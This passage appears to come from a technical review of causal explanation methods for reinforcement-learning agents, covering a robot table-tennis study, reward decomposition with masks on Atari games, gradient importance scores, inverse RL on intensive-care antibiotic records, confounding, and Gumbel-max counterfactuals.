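The table-tennis policy controls a simulated robot arm with four joints and eight artificial muscles driven by air pressure. A ball gun launches a ball, and the robot must return it to a target point on the other side of the table. The policy observes the ball's position and velocity and the arm's joint angles, joint velocities and muscle pressures. Its actions change the desired pressures. If the robot hits the ball, the reward depends on how close the ball lands to the target. If it misses, the penalty is the shortest distance between the ball and the racket.

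The maps for τ revealed several patterns:

- Episodes went well if the arm swung back before the ball arrived and forward as it arrived. They went badly if the arm swung forward too early.
- Balls travelling towards the outer edge of the table were harder to return.
- Balls that bounced closer to the net, further from the robot, were also harder.
- Around the moment of contact, a high racket held further out was better than a low racket close to the robot's base.

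To check these patterns, Kekić and colleagues plotted where 400 missed balls passed relative to the racket. More balls passed above the racket than below it, and more on the outer side than on the inner side. This fits the finding that the racket should often have been higher and further out. It is weaker evidence that outer balls are harder, because the robot may have received more of them. The share of balls missed in each part of the table would show whether outer balls are harder.

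The larger problem is that nobody shifted the ball. If balls bouncing near the net also always arrived faster, and only their speed made them difficult, a τ that uses the bounce position would fit the data as well as one that uses the speed. Shifting the robot's muscle pressures could not show which τ is right, because nothing the robot does affects the ball before contact. *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* acknowledges this problem for the linear method, where the reduction is no longer unique if some variables that enter Z are never shifted.

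The patterns in the arm's movement have somewhat better support, since changing the muscle pressures does move the arm. But the policy also moves the arm in response to the ball. A difficult ball could both draw the racket into an unusual position and lower the reward, which would make the ball a confounder. The heat maps for τ are best read as descriptions of good and bad episodes, useful for deciding where to look for a cause.

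The linear method found that the moments just before and during contact mattered most, but its maps couldn't show which positions were good or bad at those moments. The nonlinear maps required about 3,400 processor-core hours of simulation. They would be impractical to learn on a physical robot, because launching ten million balls, one every five seconds, would take about 19 months.

### Several causes, small shifts and other kinds of action

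The nonlinear method combines all the causes into one variable, Z. In table tennis, Z mixes the timing of the swing, the position of the racket and the difficulty of the ball, and readers have to separate them by looking at the maps. The linear method can learn several causes, as it did with the springs, by penalising causes that draw on the same variables. Kekić and colleagues think the nonlinear method could also do this with an additional term in the loss.

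Very small shifts have effects that are hard to distinguish from noise, while large ones change the behaviour the method is supposed to explain. Kekić and colleagues increased the shifts until the average reward began to drop noticeably, and used that strength. The resulting explanation covers only behaviour close to what the policy already does. It may show that a slightly later swing would help, but not whether an entirely different stroke would be better.

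The method also explains the reward rather than the decision. It can reveal that a policy applies too little negative torque near the top, but not what in the policy's network or its observations leads to that choice. In principle, one could instead make the target Y the torque at a particular step and shift only the earlier actions, which would show how the agent's past actions influence its present one.

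Adding a number to an action makes sense for torques and air pressures, but not for a choice such as "build barracks". For agents that choose from a list of actions, like the one in StarCraft II, Kekić and colleagues suggest shifting the continuous numbers from which the policy calculates each action's probability. They did not try this in their experiments.

Image inputs would pose a different problem, because a separate heat map for every pixel would be unreadable. Kekić and colleagues suggest processing the images first, for example by dividing them into objects. The explanation would then depend on whether that step identified the right objects.

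## Causal importance from learned features and dynamics models

Kekić and colleagues change an agent's actions at random and base the causal part of their explanation on those changes. In two other methods, "causal" refers to what a neural network learns while the agent trains as usual. Causal state distillation learns which parts of the state go with which part of the reward. ExplainableSCM learns to predict the next state and scores each variable by how strongly the prediction responds to it. Neither method needs an expert to say how the variables in a game influence each other, but their results aren't checked by changing one variable at a time in the game itself.

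### Splitting the reward into parts

Causal state distillation builds on reward decomposition, which Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, adapted from a technique for faster learning into a way to explain decisions. A Q-value estimates the total future reward if the agent takes a given action now and then follows its policy. If the reward is a sum of parts, the agent can learn a separate Q-value for each part:

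Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

To explain why the agent preferred one action to another, we subtract their Q-values part by part. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Gopher, an Atari game in which a farmer protects carrots from a burrowing gopher. The agent earns 0.8 for hitting the gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole. In one state it moves left instead of pressing left and fire together. The gopher part of the Q-value is 0.882 for moving left and 0.486 for the alternative, while the hole part is 0.683 and 0.730. Moving left therefore gains 0.396 on the gopher and loses 0.047 on holes. This gives the teleological explanation that the agent moves left for the sake of the gopher reward.

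When a reward has many parts, the full list of gains and losses can overwhelm a reader. Juozapaitis and colleagues split the LunarLander reward into eight parts. They shorten the explanation to the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages, plus the disadvantages that make every advantage in that set necessary.

Each part's Q-value has to reflect the policy that the agent follows. An older algorithm updates each part as if the agent would choose all later actions to maximize that part alone. In CliffWorld, a small grid with gold, treasure, monsters and cliffs, an agent trained this way stopped directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its Q-value for gold included gold it could still go back for, but taking the treasure would have ended the episode. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every part assuming the agent will next take the action with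 the highest total Q-value. They prove that the parts then converge to the correct values, at least in problems small enough to store every Q-value in a table.

A correct Q-value is an interventional quantity, so reward decomposition can describe the effects of an action without a graph. Someone has to split the reward first, although in *TalkToAgent* a language model does this by rewriting the reward function's code.

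The Q-values don't show which features of the state they depend on. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) notes that each part of the reward typically depends on only some of the features. Lu and colleagues try to learn which ones.

### Masks over the state

They begin by assuming an SCM with three equations, each with its own independent noise term:

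- State = f(α, β, noise)
- Action = g(α, noise)
- Reward = h(α, action, noise)

α stands for the factors that matter to the action and the reward, and β for everything else that shows up in the state. So the method does have a causal graph, with five arrows, and its main assumption is that no arrow runs from β to the action or the reward. But nobody has to say what α contains, because a neural network learns that. The method is graph-free only with respect to the things its explanations mention, such as the gopher or a hole.

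The network turns the state into features ψ(s). For each part i of the reward, a mask mᵢ(s) multiplies these features by weights, where 0 hides a feature and 1 leaves it unchanged. The masked features are cᵢ = mᵢ(s) × ψ(s), and training pushes them towards three properties:

- Sufficiency: the masked features should be enough to predict the reward r. The program minimises the average of ‖Σᵢ Rᵢ(cᵢ, a) − r‖, where Rᵢ is a learned prediction of part i.
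- Sparseness: each mask should let through as little as possible. The program maximises Σᵢ H(s | cᵢ), where H is the uncertainty that remains about the full state for someone who knows only cᵢ. In practice it penalises the size of the masks.
- Orthogonality: masks for different parts should carry different information. The program minimises the sum of I(cᵢ; cⱼ) over all pairs of different parts, where I, the mutual information, measures how much one set of features reveals about the other.

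Another objective separates α from β. It relies on human knowledge, because Lu and colleagues decide in advance that the on-screen score belongs to β. The program uses a Fourier transform to split each image into amplitudes and phases, then blends the amplitudes with those of an image without the score. It trains ψ to produce nearly the same features before and after this change.

Features that predict the reward may still leave out something the agent needs in order to choose well. Lu and colleagues therefore train Q-values with and without access to the full state. With the full state, the update is

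Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − η)Qᵢ(s, a) + η[rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a*)]

where η is the learning rate, γ is the discount on later rewards, s′ is the next state and a* is the action with the highest total Q-value there. Without the full state, the masked features replace s and s′, so the agent has to act on those alone. R-Mask is the version with full-state Q-values, and it learns its masks by predicting the total reward. Q-Mask uses masked Q-values and receives the parts of the reward separately.

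### Two Atari games and a grid with a known answer

Lu and colleagues tested both versions on Gopher and on Ms. Pac-Man, where the agent earns 0.25 for a dot, 1 for an energy pill and 5 for a ghost. "Lite" versions omit the sparseness and orthogonality objectives. Agreement is how often the masked features lead to the same action as the full state. Mask size runs from 0 (everything hidden) to 1 (everything visible).

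| Version | Gopher: agreement | Gopher: mask size | Gopher: score | Ms. Pac-Man: agreement | Ms. Pac-Man: mask size | Ms. Pac-Man: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Mask | 84.6% | 0.106 | 14.5 | 65.8% | 0.435 | 27.9 |
| R-Mask Lite | 79.9% | 0.488 | 12.5 | 88.2% | 0.932 | 29.7 |
| Q-Mask | – | 0.782 | 13.6 | – | 0.0003 | 19.8 |
| Q-Mask Lite | – | 0.468 | 12.2 | – | 0.826 | 29.9 |

R-Mask did well in Gopher, where small masks usually preserved the agent's choice. In Ms. Pac-Man, the masked features led to a different action about a third of the time, so the masks often hid something that influenced the choice. The masks for ghosts and energy pills also tended to look alike, because the agent can eat a ghost only after eating a pill.

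Q-Mask's masks closed almost completely in Ms. Pac-Man, and it scored a third lower than the Lite version. It also scored lower than R-Mask, which fits the worry that masked features leave out something the agent needs. However, the two versions also differ in whether they receive the parts of the reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking. Lu and colleagues report orthogonality scores too, but these are hard to interpret. Higher scores are better according to the table's caption but worse according to the text, and some are negative, which is impossible under the stated formula.

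A toy task called Monster-Treasure is a better check because we know the correct masks. The agent moves around a 4 × 4 grid, earning 2 for reaching a treasure and losing 2 for walking into a monster. The state consists of six coordinates, two each for the agent, the monster and the treasure. A correct treasure mask hides the monster's coordinates, and a correct monster mask hides the treasure's. Q-Mask came close, with an average deviation of 0.51 (anything below 1 counts as good), while R-Mask's deviation was 1.91.

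R-Mask still predicted the total reward almost perfectly. With the treasure directly to the agent's right, its prediction for moving right was 1.998, the sum of 2.288 from one part and −0.290 from the other. The true parts are 2 and 0. Since R-Mask learns only from the total, it can add an amount to one part and subtract it from the other without changing the total. Lu and colleagues take the accurate predictions as a sign that the agent's decision is trustworthy, but those predictions are not evidence that the masks are right.

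### Gradients of a next-state model

ExplainableSCM comes from da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that also includes new experiments. The method fits a function s′ = f(s, a) to the agent's experience by minimising the squared prediction error, and the survey calls this function an SCM. The importance of variable i is the average size of the gradient:

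Iᵢ = average of |∂f/∂sᵢ|

A large value means that a small change in the variable greatly changes the predicted next state. As a causal model, f assumes very little. It lets every variable influence every variable at the next step, and it has no noise term. It is a forward model in the sense used here, whereas causal world models also learn which arrows to leave out of the causal graph.

In CartPole, where a moving cart has to balance a pole, the pole's angle was the most important feature. In LunarLander, horizontal position was the most important, followed by vertical speed. The predictions were very accurate, with correlations of 0.9997 and 0.994 between predicted and actual next states.

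The survey's main claim for these explanations is that they are stable, meaning the scores change little between similar states. The variance of the scores was 0.003 in CartPole, compared with 0.076 for the baseline (a 96% reduction), and 0.023 in LunarLander, compared with 0.074 (a 68% reduction). The average reduction was 82%.

But the baseline was random attribution. da Costa Cunha and colleagues describe it as giving every feature the same importance, which can't be quite right, because identical scores would have no variance. Random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a variance of 0.083, close to the reported figures. So the result shows that the gradient scores are steadier than noise. A program that always gave the pole's angle a score of 1 and every other feature 0 would reduce the variance by 100% without learning anything. The study does not compare the scores with saliency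 maps or any other explanation method.

### Two variables that are always equal

A small example shows how a model can predict perfectly, give stable scores and still explain wrongly. Suppose a model predicts whether the car ahead slows down (Y) from whether its driver brakes (X₁) and whether its brake lights are on (X₂). Each variable is 0 or 1. Every light in the training data works, so X₁ always equals X₂. Only braking slows the car, so the truth is Y = X₁. Now consider the model

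Y = 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂

Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 makes no errors on the training data. Penalising the sum of the squared weights, as is common in machine learning, would favour weights of 0.5 and 0.5. ExplainableSCM's gradient score would then be 0.5 for both the braking and the lights in every state, with zero variance.

The objectives of causal state distillation don't distinguish the braking from the lights either. Each is sufficient to predict the outcome, and a mask that shows only the lights is as small as one that shows only the braking. Orthogonality compares masks for different parts of the reward, so it can't distinguish between two variables within one part. The Fourier step could help only if someone already knew that the lights were not a cause.

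More data of the same kind would not help, but changing one variable alone would. If a bulb fails while the driver is braking, X₁ is 1 and X₂ is 0. The car still slows down fully, but the model predicts 0.5.

Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, train an agent to find such cases. When their learned model contains an arrow from one feature to another with a positive weight, they reward the agent for making the first feature as high as possible and the second as low as possible, then refit the model with the new data. In a grid world with keys and chests, this data produced better causal models than data from random actions or from an agent pursuing the normal reward. The method works only for combinations that the agent can bring about. A self-driving car can't break the bulb of the car ahead, for example,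 though a simulator could produce that case.

*ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) tests a trained policy by changing features in a simulator. In the paper's motivating example, a medical system learns that arm pain accompanies heart attacks and recommends emergency care for a minor arm injury. One could test whether the system relies on arm pain by removing that symptom from a patient with a heart attack and checking how well the system performs. However, it could also perform poorly because the change made the task harder. Gajcin and Dusparic therefore use the same altered situation to test policies that were trained without certain features, and suspect a spurious correlation only if one of these policies does much better.

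### Influence on the action, the next state and the reward

Even a correct importance score can answer the wrong question. "This variable matters" can mean at least three things:

- Action: if the variable changed, the agent would choose differently.
- Next state: if the variable changed and the agent still took the same action, the environment would respond differently.
- Reward: if the variable changed and the agent still took the same action, the reward would be different.

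For continuous actions, a = π(s), where π is the policy, and a short formula separates the first two. The total effect of a small change in variable i on the next state is

∂f/∂sᵢ + (∂f/∂a) × (∂π/∂sᵢ)

The last factor is the variable's influence on the action. ExplainableSCM uses only ∂f/∂sᵢ, which does not contain the policy, so two agents with opposite policies would get the same scores in the same state. In CartPole's standard equations, a small change in the pole's angle affects the next state more than an equal change in any other variable, because gravity's turning effect on the pole grows as it tilts. This would be true even if the agent ignored the angle.

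The survey mixes up two of these meanings when it interprets the LunarLander scores. It says horizontal position is important because the lander has to land in the right place, which explains why position affects the reward. In flight, gravity and thrust work the same way everywhere, so position should affect little of the next state except the next position.

R-Mask's masks concern the reward, but its agent acts on the full state. Lu and colleagues found that a saliency map for the hole-filling Q-value highlighted Gopher's scoreboard, and they treat this as an error because the score changes only after the agent earns the reward. The scoreboard doesn't cause the reward, but if the network used it, the map correctly showed an influence on the agent's choice, which a developer would want to know about.

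In another experiment in the survey, da Costa Cunha and colleagues added eight signals to CartPole that revealed the best action during training and became noise afterwards. An agent that received these signals scored 416 in training and 15 in the test, so the signals influenced its actions. But they had no effect on how the cart and pole moved, so an accurate next-state model would give them no importance for the cart and pole. A developer who confused those importance scores with an explanation of the agent's decisions would miss the cause of the failure.

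## Explaining recorded clinical decisions without a simulator

A developer can test whether a policy relies on the wrong variable by changing that variable in a simulator. A doctor's past decisions have to be explained from records alone, because nobody can rerun a patient's illness and a hospital can't withhold treatment just to improve an explanation. In *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020) estimate what each available treatment would have done for a patient, then infer which of those results the doctor's choices favour. The method could also explain an artificial agent when only records of its decisions are available.

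### From choices to preferences

Inverse reinforcement learning takes an expert's behaviour and infers a reward that the behaviour seems to maximise. Bica and colleagues build this reward from potential outcomes in their version, counterfactual inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL).

Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to treat a tumour. The history h contains the patient's measurements so far and all earlier treatments, and a is the doctor's choice now. If U is the tumour's volume and Z is the severity of side effects at the next step, the reward is

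R(h, a) = w_U × E[U[a] | h] + w_Z × E[Z[a] | h]

E[U[a] | h] is the expected tumour volume if a patient with history h receives treatment a. The doctor wants both tumour volume and side effects to be low, so both weights are negative. Weights of −0.7 for tumour volume and −0.3 for side effects describe a doctor who treats aggressively, and swapping them describes a cautious one. The weights are a teleological explanation because they explain the doctor's choices by the results those choices are meant to achieve.

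The program finds the weights as follows:

1. It trains a neural network on the records to predict a patient's next measurements from the history and the treatment.
2. It predicts the outcomes of every treatment the doctor chose, adds them up over time with less weight on later ones, and averages over patients. This gives one total for each outcome, such as tumour volume.
3. It picks random weights and finds the policy that would maximise the resulting reward.
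4. It estimates the same totals for that policy.
5. It sets new weights equal to the difference between the doctor's totals and a blend of the earlier policies' totals, then finds the best policy for those weights.
6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 until the difference is very small, or for at most 50 rounds, and keeps the weights whose policy came closest to the doctor.

Step 4 is difficult because a candidate policy may treat patients whom the doctor left untreated, and the records don't show what would have followed. The program fills the gap with its own predictions. If φ(h, a) is the list of predicted outcomes, the totals μ satisfy

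μ(h, a) = φ(h, a) + γ × average of μ(h′, a′)

where γ is the discount on later outcomes, h′ is the history extended by the treatment and its predicted outcomes, and a′ is the policy's next choice. The outcome model therefore does part of a simulator's job, one step at a time. It extends the history with an average outcome, which can be misleading. If a drug cures half of the patients and leaves the other half critically ill, the program plans the next treatment for a moderately ill patient who doesn't exist.

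Bica and colleagues call their predictions counterfactual, but the predictions are interventional, like CEMA's rollouts. The weights describe how a doctor effectively behaves. Bica and colleagues don't claim that doctors calculate any of this.

### Simulated doctors and real antibiotics

Nobody knows a real doctor's true weights, so Bica and colleagues first trained artificial doctors with weights they had chosen. Each treatment shrank a simulated tumour and worsened side effects over the next five steps. They generated 10,000 patient histories per doctor and tried to recover the weights from the histories alone.

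Over ten runs, CIRL estimated a cautious doctor's weights of −0.3 and −0.7 more accurately than the alternatives did. A version with an ordinary recurrent network as its outcome model also found that side effects mattered more, but its weights varied much more between runs. A version that used only the latest measurements failed, which is good evidence that history matters when treatments have lasting effects. CIRL's policy chose the same treatment as this doctor 81.8% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the best alternative.

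The team then studied 6,631 intensive-care patients in the public MIMIC-III database who had received antibiotics. Temperature had the largest weight, followed by white blood cell count. CIRL matched 83.4% of the doctors' decisions, compared with 77.5% for the best alternative. The comparison doesn't include a simple rule such as continuing the patient's current treatment, which might also do well because a course of antibiotics usually lasts for days.

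Bica and colleagues point out that the large weights on temperature and white blood cells agree with medical guidelines. But doctors give antibiotics to feverish patients mainly because fever can be a sign of infection, rather than to lower their temperature. The weights may therefore reflect what prompts the decision rather than its purpose, even though the formula defines them as preferences over outcomes. The guidelines are consistent with both interpretations.

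Different weights can also lead to the same choices. Suppose a treatment always improves the tumour score by 10 points and worsens the side-effect score by 5. A doctor with weights of −0.7 and −0.3 would always treat, and so would one with weights of −0.4 and −0.6, because 0.4 × 10 is still more than 0.6 × 5. We could not tell from the records which outcome mattered more to the doctor. Records of patients with different expected benefits and side effects would narrow the range of possible weights.

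Even correct weights depend on the units of the outcomes. In the simulation, tumour volume runs up to 50 and side effects up to 15, and the program rescales both to between 0 and 1, so the weights compare the whole range of one outcome with the whole range of the other.

### Two worlds with the same records

The preferences can only be as good as the predicted outcomes. Bica and colleagues rely on three of the usual assumptions for potential outcomes at every step of treatment: consistency, unconfoundedness (no hidden confounders), and positivity, or overlap (some chance of each treatment for every history). The last two replace most of what a graph would have to establish.

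A constructed example shows what can go wrong. Half of a hospital's patients are severe cases, and doctors treat all of these and nobody else. In the records, 50% of treated patients and 80% of untreated patients recover. Here are two worlds that would produce exactly these figures:

| | World A: treated | World A: untreated | World B: treated | World B: untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 50% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
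| Mild cases | 50% | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| All patients | 50% | 80% | 70% | 50% |

In world A, severity has no effect on recovery, and treatment lowers the chance of recovery by 30 percentage points. In world B, treatment raises it by 30 points for severe cases and by 10 for mild ones, an average of 20. The hospital observes only treated severe cases and untreated mild ones, and the recovery rates for these two groups are the same in both worlds.

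The doctors' behaviour has a different explanation in each world. In world B, they treat the patients who benefit most, which would be the ideal policy if they considered the treatment's side effects as bad as losing, say, 20 points of recovery. In world A, the treatment harms everyone equally, so a preference for recovery can't explain why they treat anybody. An analyst who assumed world A when world B was true would conclude that the doctors cared about something other than recovery, or even preferred patients not to recover.

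If the records omit severity, world B has a hidden confounder. If they include it, there is no hidden confounder, but overlap fails because every severe case was treated and no mild case was. Records from a million more patients treated in the same way would not fix either problem.

Now suppose the doctors in world B treat 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones, and record severity. Overall, 54% of treated patients recover and 74% of untreated ones, so treatment still looks harmful. But comparing patients of equal severity shows the true gains of 30 and 10 points. Without a record of severity, the analyst would see only the misleading 20-point loss, however much treatment varied. The analyst therefore needs both variation in treatment and a record of severity.

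Overlap can also be too small to give reliable estimates. If doctors treat 99% of severe cases, 1,000 such patients include only ten who went untreated, and one extra recovery among those ten raises the estimated recovery rate without treatment by 10 percentage points. The need for overlap can conflict with the aim of inferring preferences, because a doctor who always makes the best choice for a given history reveals those preferences clearly but leaves no evidence about the alternatives.

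Bica and colleagues satisfied both assumptions in their simulation by making the artificial doctors use only the recorded history and choose with some randomness. The good results therefore show that the procedure works when the assumptions hold, but not how inaccurate the weights would be if the assumptions failed.

Hospital records can omit confounders, which are factors that affect both treatment and outcome. *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), gives socioeconomic status as an example. A doctor may also notice that a patient looks pale and never write it down. The MIMIC-III sample has a separate problem, because it contains only patients who received antibiotics at some point during their stay. Patients who recovered without any are missing, which could make the results of not treating look worse than they were.

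The choice of prediction network does not remove these problems. CIRL's network learns a summary of the history that carries as little information as possible about which treatment the patient received. This is meant to keep doctors' habits from distorting predictions for treatments they rarely chose. But the network can use only the variables in the records, and if severity largely determines treatment, removing information about treatment may also remove some information about severity.

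### What a graph would add

A causal graph turns a general worry about confounding into specific instructions. In the hospital, it would have arrows from severity to treatment, from severity to recovery, and from treatment to recovery. Severity opens a "back-door" path between treatment and recovery, a connection that would exist even if treatment did nothing. The graph therefore shows that the analyst must adjust for severity. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, describe the formula for doing so, which in this case is

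P(recovery | do(treat)) = Σ P(severity) × P(recovery | treat, severity)

The sum runs over severe and mild cases, and "do" marks an intervention. In world B, the sum is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%, which is the correct rate if everyone received treatment.

A graph can also show that an effect can be estimated despite a hidden confounder. Suppose severity is unrecorded, but the prescription affects recovery only through the drug's level in the blood, and severity affects that level only through the prescription. The analyst can then estimate the effect of the prescription on the drug level and the effect of the drug level on recovery, and combine the two, which is called front-door adjustment. A list of recorded variables wouldn't show that the drug level can be used this way.

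If severity is hidden and no such intermediate variable exists, the effect is not identifiable, so no adjustment can recover it from the records. The two worlds prove this. Both fit the three-arrow graph, since an arrow allows an influence without requiring one, and both produce the same records. But the effect is a loss of 30 points in one world and a gain of 20 in the other, and no formula can return both answers from the same records. The records alone are compatible with any average effect from −65 to +35 points, because the recovery rates in the two unobserved groups could each be anything from 0% to 100%.

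A graph can also help identify variables that should be left out of the adjustment. Schulte and Poupart discuss a known problem with systems that learn to drive by imitation. If braking and the car's own brake light share a time stamp, the system may learn to brake only when the light is already on. Similarly, if a hospital record groups measurements by day, a temperature taken after the antibiotic was given might appear to be part of the history that led to that decision. In a graph, an arrow from the antibiotic to that temperature would show the analyst that the temperature should be left out.

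CIRL conditions on the entire recorded history, so it doesn't require choosing which variables to adjust for. But Gorbach and colleagues' example showed that adjusting for an extra background variable can create bias as well as remove it.

Drawing the graph doesn't supply missing data. If doctors never treat mild cases, nobody has observed the recovery rate for treated mild cases, which is needed for the formula above. Someone also has to justify the arrow from severity to recovery from medical knowledge, because these records can't establish whether it belongs in the graph.

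### Learning from one's own actions

Hidden confounding is a problem for someone who studies another person's decisions. Schulte and Poupart argue that an agent learning online, from its own actions, doesn't face it. Rewards come after actions, so they can't cause them. That leaves common causes as the only way for the observed link between an action and its reward to differ from the causal effect. But an agent's action depends only on its inputs and perhaps a random number that affects nothing else. Once the agent takes its inputs into account, no hidden common cause remains. If o contains all the inputs that influenced the action a, then

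P(reward | o, do(a)) = P(reward | o, a)

Seeing and doing give the same answer, and the agent never needs to know the graph.

The main example is a footballer near the goal. The player and the goalkeeper each have a 50% chance of being healthy. The player shoots only when healthy, and a shot scores only if the player is healthy and the goalkeeper is not. Players know their own health, so a healthy player who learns from experience correctly concludes that half of all shots score. A coach who can't see the players' health also observes that half of all shots score. But if the coach told every player near the goal to shoot, only a quarter of the shots would score, because half of the players would be injured.

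The central condition is that the learner must see everything the acting policy used. Online learning meets this condition, and learning from someone else's records can too if nothing relevant is hidden. Schulte and Poupart give the example of AlphaGo, which first learned from expert games of Go, where both players see the whole board. The agent must also have tried the action in question. The coach could get the correct figure of one quarter by adjusting for health, but the calculation requires the scoring rate of injured players who shoot. Injured players in the example never shoot, so match records could not provide this rate, and its value of zero comes from the assumed model.

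Explaining an agent's decisions causally requires logs that include all of its inputs. If a company stores the actions and rewards but only some of the inputs, the agent may have learned correct causal effects, but an analyst working from the logs could mistake the effect of a missing input for the effect of an action.

Bareinboim and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion. In their shop example, where shared human errors affect both orders and stock, the MDP obtained by watching the manager differs from the one obtained by letting an agent place the orders. The difference is also large for profits. According to their equations, the recorded chance of a profit each day is 10% whatever the manager orders, so the decision seems not to matter. When an agent places orders unaffected by those errors, the chance is 82% if it restocks only when the stockroom is full (an oddity of the artificial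 example) and 18% if it does the opposite.

An agent that placed its own orders would learn the second MDP, as Schulte and Poupart would predict. Someone with only the manager's records couldn't tell that the first MDP was misleading, because a shop with no shared errors, where orders made no difference to profit, could produce the same records.

The two papers differ more over whether decision-makers know the causes of their own choices. Schulte and Poupart discuss Bareinboim's earlier example of a gambler who learns online but may not notice that drunkenness influences both the choice of bet and its result. They reply that a computer program is unlikely to have this problem because its interface fixes its possible inputs. Bareinboim and colleagues cite research suggesting that unconscious brain activity shapes human decisions, and doubt that anyone can record everything that influences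 those decisions. Schulte and Poupart's reply is convincing for most software agents but not for doctors, who may respond to a patient's appearance without realising it.

Online learning also leaves some questions about individual cases unanswered. Suppose a healthy player near the goal passes instead of shooting, and the team scores a moment later, which reveals that the goalkeeper was injured. The player would certainly have scored with an earlier shot, though the estimated chance before the goal was only 50%. Schulte and Poupart call "Would the player have scored by shooting?" a hindsight question and show that answering it requires a causal model even when there are no hidden confounders. A family asking whether a different treatment would have saved a particular patient is asking the same kind of question, and CIRL's averages over similar patients can't answer it.

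## Counterfactuals when many causal models fit the same process

Even if the patient's hospital had a perfect simulator that gave the true probability of every result for every state and treatment, the family's question could still have no definite answer. The probabilities show how often each treatment works, but not whether both treatments would fail in the same patients.

For patients in a certain state, antibiotic a works 60% of the time and antibiotic b works 70% of the time. A doctor treats a patient with a, and it fails. Would b have worked?

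If we reset the simulator to the moment of the decision and run it many times with b, 70% of the rollouts end in a cure. This is the interventional answer, the kind that CEMA and AXIS get from their rollouts. It doesn't use the fact that a failed in this patient, which may be evidence about the infection.

### Between 25% and 100%

Each patient belongs to one of four groups, depending on which of the antibiotics a and b would work for them. The table shows three ways of dividing 100 patients among the groups. In all three, a works for 60 patients and b for 70.

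| | Every infection that resists b also resists a | Resistance to a and b is unrelated | No infection resists both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 60 | 42 | 30 |
| Only a works | 0 | 18 | 30 |
| Only b works | 10 | 28 | 40 |
| Neither works | 30 | 12 | 0 |
| Chance that b would have worked, given that a failed | 25% | 70% | 100% |

The chance can't go below 25%. Antibiotic b works for 70 patients and a works for only 60, so b must work for at least 10 of the 40 patients for whom a fails. The upper limit is 100% because the 70 patients for whom b works could include all 40 for whom a fails.

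A randomised trial could not narrow this range, because each patient would receive only one antibiotic and the success rates would be 60% and 70% in every column. Averaging the counterfactual answers over all patients doesn't help either, because the average is always 70%. In the left-hand column, for example, b would have worked for all of the 60% of patients whom a cured and for 25% of the other 40%, which makes 70% overall.

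A causal graph would not settle the answer either, since all three columns have the same graph, with an arrow from treatment to cure. The answer depends on the equations. In the lane-change example, the passenger's answer was 50% because the car changed lanes at low values of the noise term U3, with or without braking ahead. If, near a junction with no braking, it instead changed lanes when U3 was above 0.7, it would still change lanes in 30% of such scenes, and the graph would keep its three arrows. But U3 was below 0.6 on the passenger's drive, so the car would certainly have stayed in its lane. The same graph and probabilities are therefore consistent with any answer from 0% to 50%.

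### The Gumbel-max model

Medical malpractice cases raise counterfactual questions, because the patient has to show that the injury would not have happened without the doctor's mistake. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) uses this example to introduce a method that picks one of the many SCMs that fit an MDP.

They first show how arbitrary the choice of structural causal model (SCM) can be. Four outcomes have probabilities of 25%, 25%, 30% and 20% under the action taken, and 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% under an alternative. The second outcome occurs. A simple SCM gives each outcome a segment of the line from 0 to 1, as long as its probability, and returns the outcome whose segment contains a random number. The counterfactual reuses that number with the alternative action's probabilities. If the segments are in numerical order,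 the alternative would certainly have led to the third outcome. If the last two segments swap places, it would certainly have led to the fourth.

The third outcome is an odd answer, because the alternative action makes it less likely and leaves the probability of the second unchanged. Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers with a condition called counterfactual stability. Let p be the probabilities under the action taken and p′ those under the alternative. If outcome i occurred, the alternative could have led to a different outcome j only if

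p′ⱼ / pⱼ > p′ᵢ / pᵢ

The Gumbel-max SCM satisfies this condition. It gives every outcome a random score and returns the outcome with the highest one:

outcome = the j with the largest value of log pⱼ + gⱼ

Each gⱼ is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution and can be computed as −log(−log u), where u is a uniform random number. This makes the probability of selecting outcome j equal to pⱼ. To answer a counterfactual question, the program draws values of g consistent with what happened, keeps them fixed while replacing p with p′, and checks which outcome is selected.

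For the antibiotics, the Gumbel-max answer is 25%. Switching from a to b makes a cure more likely and failure less likely, so stability implies that b would work for everyone whom a cures. The "only a works" group is therefore empty, which leaves the left-hand column of the table. This is a strong assumption for real antibiotics, since bacteria can resist one drug and not another.

With more than two outcomes, stability alone may not determine the answer. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues, 2021) derives a formula for how often a Gumbel-max model keeps the same outcome. In the four-outcome example, the formula gives a 77% chance that the second outcome would have happened again and a 23% chance of the fourth. Another SCM could keep the second outcome every time, because that outcome is equally likely under both actions. Lorberbom and colleagues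 prove that no single rule can keep outcomes the same as often as possible for every pair of probability distributions. They propose training the SCM for a particular purpose, such as estimating average treatment effects with as little random variation as possible. This is a sensible way to save computing time, but it doesn't make the SCM more likely to be right about an individual patient.

### Explanations from a single model

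Oberst and Sontag used their SCM to find faults in a learned policy for treating sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They simulated 1,000 patients, hid the patients' glucose levels and whether they had diabetes, and trained a policy on the rest of the data. Two standard estimates suggested that this policy was better than the one that had treated the patients, though it was worse. They then used the SCM to generate counterfactual versions of each patient's treatment. In 10% of cases, the patient had died but the SCM predicted that they would probably have lived under the new policy.

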